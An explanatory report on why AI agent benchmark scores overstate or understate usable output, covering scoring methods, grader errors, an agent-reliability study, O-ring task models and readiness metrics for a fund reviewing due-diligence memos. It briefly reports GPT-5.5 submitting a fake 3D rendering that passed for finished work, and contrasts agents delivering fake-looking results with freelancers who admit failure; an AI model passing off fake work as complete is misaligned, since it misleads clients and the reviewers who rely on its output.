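To find out why a benchmark score differs from the usable rate, an evaluator can change one feature of the test at a time. Suppose a vendor reports that its system scores 92 percent on due-diligence memos. The vendor averaged the share of criteria met, kept the best of three attempts, used an AI grader and supplied tidy files. The evaluator might get these results, with each change added to the ones before it:

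| Change to the test | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Count only memos without a fatal defect | 80% |
| Use one attempt instead of the best of three | 68% |
| Have people recheck the AI grader's verdicts | 54% |
| Use disorganized files from real acquisitions | 40% |
| Weight each memo by the price of the company | 31% |

The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the changes. Some of them can also raise a score.

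Averaging over the parts of an output usually gives a score higher than the share of outputs that are usable. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed criteria, but found that a deliverable could meet them and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design, so they switched to a single overall verdict. An average can also be too low if many of the criteria cover things the user doesn't need.

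Averaging over tasks gives a cheap task the same weight as an expensive one. Manus completed 2.5 percent of the freelance projects, but these made up only 1.2 percent of the total value, or $1,720 out of $143,991. Its six successful projects were worth an average of $287, compared with $600 for the whole set. Measuring by value can also change how models rank. Grok 4 completed five projects worth $858 in total, while GPT-5 completed four worth $1,180.

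A project's price reflects the value of completing it but doesn't measure the losses a failure could cause, so an evaluator has to report those losses separately. For example, paying an invoice takes minutes, but paying the wrong supplier could be expensive. If an agent mostly fails on tasks where mistakes do little harm, an unweighted average makes it look worse than it is.

People also disagree about which tasks belong in the average. GDPval chose its occupations from the industries that contribute most to the US economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call this a mistake because AI's economic impact is very uneven. Their benchmark concentrates on fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. That focus makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but the fund would do better to weight tasks by how often they occur in its own work.

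**Reporting the best of several attempts** can only raise the score. This is misleading unless the user can also make several attempts and recognize the best one. Developers can do something similar by trying several set-ups and reporting the best. Mazeika and colleagues ran GPT-5 with two sets of tools. It completed 1.7 percent of projects with one and 0.8 percent with the other, and they used the better result in their main comparison. They reported both figures, but the difference was only two projects and could be luck. An evaluator can check by rerunning the chosen set-up on new tasks.

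**Graders that miss defects** also raise the score. In the July update of the Remote Labor Index, AI graders that the researchers had calibrated on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's completion rate by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8's by about 2.5, though they ranked the models roughly correctly. 新智元 describes a 3D modelling project in which GPT-5.5 submitted a fake rendering, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model and examining its geometry.

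When few outputs are acceptable, even occasional wrong passes can greatly inflate the score, just as false alarms inflate a low defect rate. Human graders can miss defects too. The original evaluators of the Remote Labor Index spent an average of 11 minutes on each deliverable, although the researchers then audited every one that passed. Some coding benchmarks also fail good work, which lowers the score.

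**Tasks cleaner than real work** usually make a system look more capable than it would be in an office. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the information a task needs. An employee may have to find that information among unrelated files, ask what the client wants and follow company policy. About 5 percent of GDPval tasks are also set at a past date and ask, for example, for an analysis of a period that was then upcoming. A model with web access might be able to look up what happened.

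An evaluator can measure this effect by running the same tasks with and without the clutter. Comparing different benchmarks is less useful. APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and law, adds irrelevant and duplicate files, and its top score in February was 30 percent. But its developers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so the clutter may not be the main reason for the low score.

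Test conditions can also be worse than real ones. In the first runs of the Remote Labor Index, agents had a one-hour limit and lacked much of the software the projects required. Benchmark developers often want tasks that current models fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) relays advice that the leading models should score between 0.1 and 10 percent when a benchmark is released. A low score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model does ordinary work.

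### Reliability and accuracy

A score that measures success on real tasks still doesn't show whether the agent will succeed on them again, or whether it can tell when it has failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured these properties for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It tested the models on the 165 research and file-handling tasks in GAIA and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in τ-bench.

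The other 24 airline tasks were left out because an earlier study had found errors in them, such as wrong answers in the key. Models were significantly more accurate on the remaining tasks. They also seemed less overconfident, because an agent that is sure of a right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

Agents attempted each task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats. They used twelve metrics in four groups:

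- Consistency (four metrics): whether repeated runs have the same outcome, involve similar actions in a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness (three metrics): how much accuracy drops when instructions, tools or formats change.
- Predictability (three metrics): whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate and is higher for successes than for failures.
- Safety (two metrics): how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are.

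Over two years, overall reliability improved much less than accuracy. It rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules and gave confidence levels closer to their actual success rates, but were only slightly more consistent. On GAIA, they were no better at reporting higher confidence when they succeeded than when they failed, and some of the newest were worse. A reviewer therefore can't rely on an agent's confidence to decide which outputs to check.

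#### Why safety stays out of the average

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average can hide rare disasters. The safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations),

where severity ranges from 0.25 to 1.

Suppose an agent scores 0.80 in each of the three groups other than safety, and 0.99 in safety because it commits a violation of the highest severity in 1 percent of tasks. Averaging all four scores would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.8475. An agent with the same other scores that never broke a rule would get 0.85. A company could barely tell from these overall scores which agent might expose its customers' data. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, which an agent must meet regardless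 of its other scores.

#### Objections to the weights

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are subjective. An auditor may want an agent to take the same steps every time, but this could be a disadvantage in creative work. An agent that solves a problem in two different ways loses marks for consistency even if both ways work.

A more serious objection is that their measure of consistent outcomes can fall when an agent becomes far more useful. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its runs at a task, its consistency is (2*p* − 1)², so five failures in five runs score 1, just as five successes do. An agent that used to fail every time and now has an 80 percent chance of success on each run drops from 1 to 0.36, even though its chance of three successes in a row has risen from 0 to 51 percent.

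Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate reliability from ability. But with this design, consistency can fall when models start to solve tasks they used to fail, which could explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability. Robustness also had little room to improve, because most models already coped well with failing tools and changed formats. The share of usable work may therefore have grown more than the small rise in the overall score suggests. The results are better evidence that agents still often succeed on one run and fail on the next.

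The study includes GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but no model released after mid-2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, was still inconsistent on about a third of CoworkerBench tasks, but those tasks are too different from GAIA and τ-bench to show whether consistency has improved.

### When task qualities multiply

Economists face a similar problem when they estimate which jobs AI could take over. They often rate how well AI could do each task in a job, then combine the ratings with a linear formula such as an average. If AI can do nine of a job's ten tasks, the job might count as 90 percent exposed to automation.

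In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which task qualities multiply. Kremer called it the *O-ring* model after the rubber seal whose failure led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Leaving out the contribution of capital, expected output is

*n* × *B* × *q*₁*q*₂…*qₙ*,

where *n* is the number of tasks, each done by one worker, and *B* is the output per worker if every task is done perfectly. The quality *qᵢ* is the average share of the product's value left after any mistakes in task *i*. If AI does nine tasks perfectly and ruins the tenth, average quality is 90 percent but output is zero. A person who does the tenth task at a quality of 0.95 raises output from zero to 95 percent of the maximum.

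In this model, improving one task raises output more when the other tasks are done well. Raising one task's quality from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 9.1 percent of maximum output if the other nine are at 0.99, but only 3.9 percent if they are at 0.9.

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks. If AI takes over five of ten tasks, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the other five and do them better. Those tasks also become more valuable, so the worker's income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that linear exposure indices overstate how many workers AI will displace when tasks depend on one another in this way.

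The O-ring model can also imply sudden jumps in automation. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together to benefit, even if AI improves gradually. An index that averages over tasks would then rise slowly, while automation stayed low for years and jumped once AI could do the last few tasks.

Multiplying success rates understates readiness for jobs made up of unrelated tasks. If an assistant answers 20 separate emails and gets one wrong, the other 19 are still useful. Multiplying also doesn't account for noticing a bad result and trying again.

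*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) includes that possibility. In its model, AI can carry out several steps in a row while a person checks only the final result. Suppose AI gets each of three steps right 90 percent of the time, and the person restarts the AI whenever a check fails. The chain succeeds 73 percent of the time, so the person needs 1.4 checks on average. Checking after every step would take 3.3 checks. If AI got each step right only half the time, checking only the final result would take eight checks on average, and checking every step would take six. Chaining can therefore save time even if about a quarter of the results are unusable, as long as the final check is reliable and takes no longer than checking a single step.

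Their data suggest that the order of tasks matters. Among occupations with the same share of steps suited to AI, people used AI for substantially fewer steps when the suitable ones were scattered through the workflow. For example, a lecturer can hand background research, slides and examples to AI together, while a tutor does similar work between exchanges with a student. The evidence is indirect, though, because a GPT model generated the order of steps for each occupation.

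### When strict scores understate usefulness

An output that fails a strict test can still save most of the work. Suppose an AI system writes product descriptions for a shop, and 60 percent of them have an obvious mistake. Reading a description takes three minutes and fixing an obvious mistake takes five, so each description takes six minutes on average. If writing one by hand takes 30 minutes, the system saves 80 percent of the time, even though only 40 percent of its descriptions are usable as written. If the mistakes were hard to find, the decision whether to rely on review would also depend on how many of them reviewers catch and how much harm the missed ones do.

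A strict score for a first attempt also doesn't measure what an agent could do with feedback. METR's merge study and Epoch AI's October test both allowed only one attempt. In the July runs of the Remote Labor Index, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the instructions and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, says this process turned extra spending into better work.

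If agents make these revisions before delivery, the improved work should count towards the usable rate. If a person has to point out the problems, the system may still be worth using, but the evaluator should count that person's time against it.

Strict scores can also mislead when there is no comparable score for people. The Remote Labor Index compares AI with finished projects that freelancers supplied as samples of their work, after reviewers removed unsuitable ones. It therefore doesn't show how often a newly hired freelancer would deliver acceptable work. People do fail strict tests, as the human results in METR's merge study and CoworkerBench show.

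A person and an AI system that fail equally often aren't interchangeable, because their failures may differ in severity and in how easy they are to notice. A freelancer who can't finish on time usually tells the client, while an agent may deliver a fake rendering that looks finished.

These objections are strongest when someone checks the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone. For an agent that sends payments without approval, the strict score comes close to measuring what the user needs, because a payment to the wrong account can be hard to recover.

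### What a readiness report should state

A buyer needs at least five results, all for the same intended use. Suppose the fund has experts examine 300 AI-written memos thoroughly, and separately puts the same memos through its ordinary review. A report might give these figures:

| Result | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usable rate | Share of outputs without a fatal defect as delivered | 276 of 300 memos, or 92% (95% interval: 88–95%) |
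| Severity of failures | Loss if nobody finds the defect | Under $100,000 for 20 memos, over $1 million for 4 |
| Repair time | Work needed once someone has found the defect | Median of 15 minutes, maximum of two days |
| Detection rate | Share of defective memos that the ordinary review catches | 17 of 24, or 71% (95% interval: 51–85%) |
| Human baseline | The same results for people doing the same work | 93 of 100 analysts' memos usable |

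Without review, 8 percent of the AI-written memos would mislead someone. With the ordinary review and repairs, 2.3 percent (7 of the 300) would. That is lower than the 7 percent for analysts' unreviewed memos, but the fund would need to know how well review works on the analysts' memos before concluding that AI is more reliable.

The fund should also ask for the detection rate at each level of severity. If the ordinary review caught the four most expensive defects, the remaining risk might be acceptable. If those four were among the seven it missed, the review would have prevented only the smaller losses, with the same overall detection rate of 71 percent.
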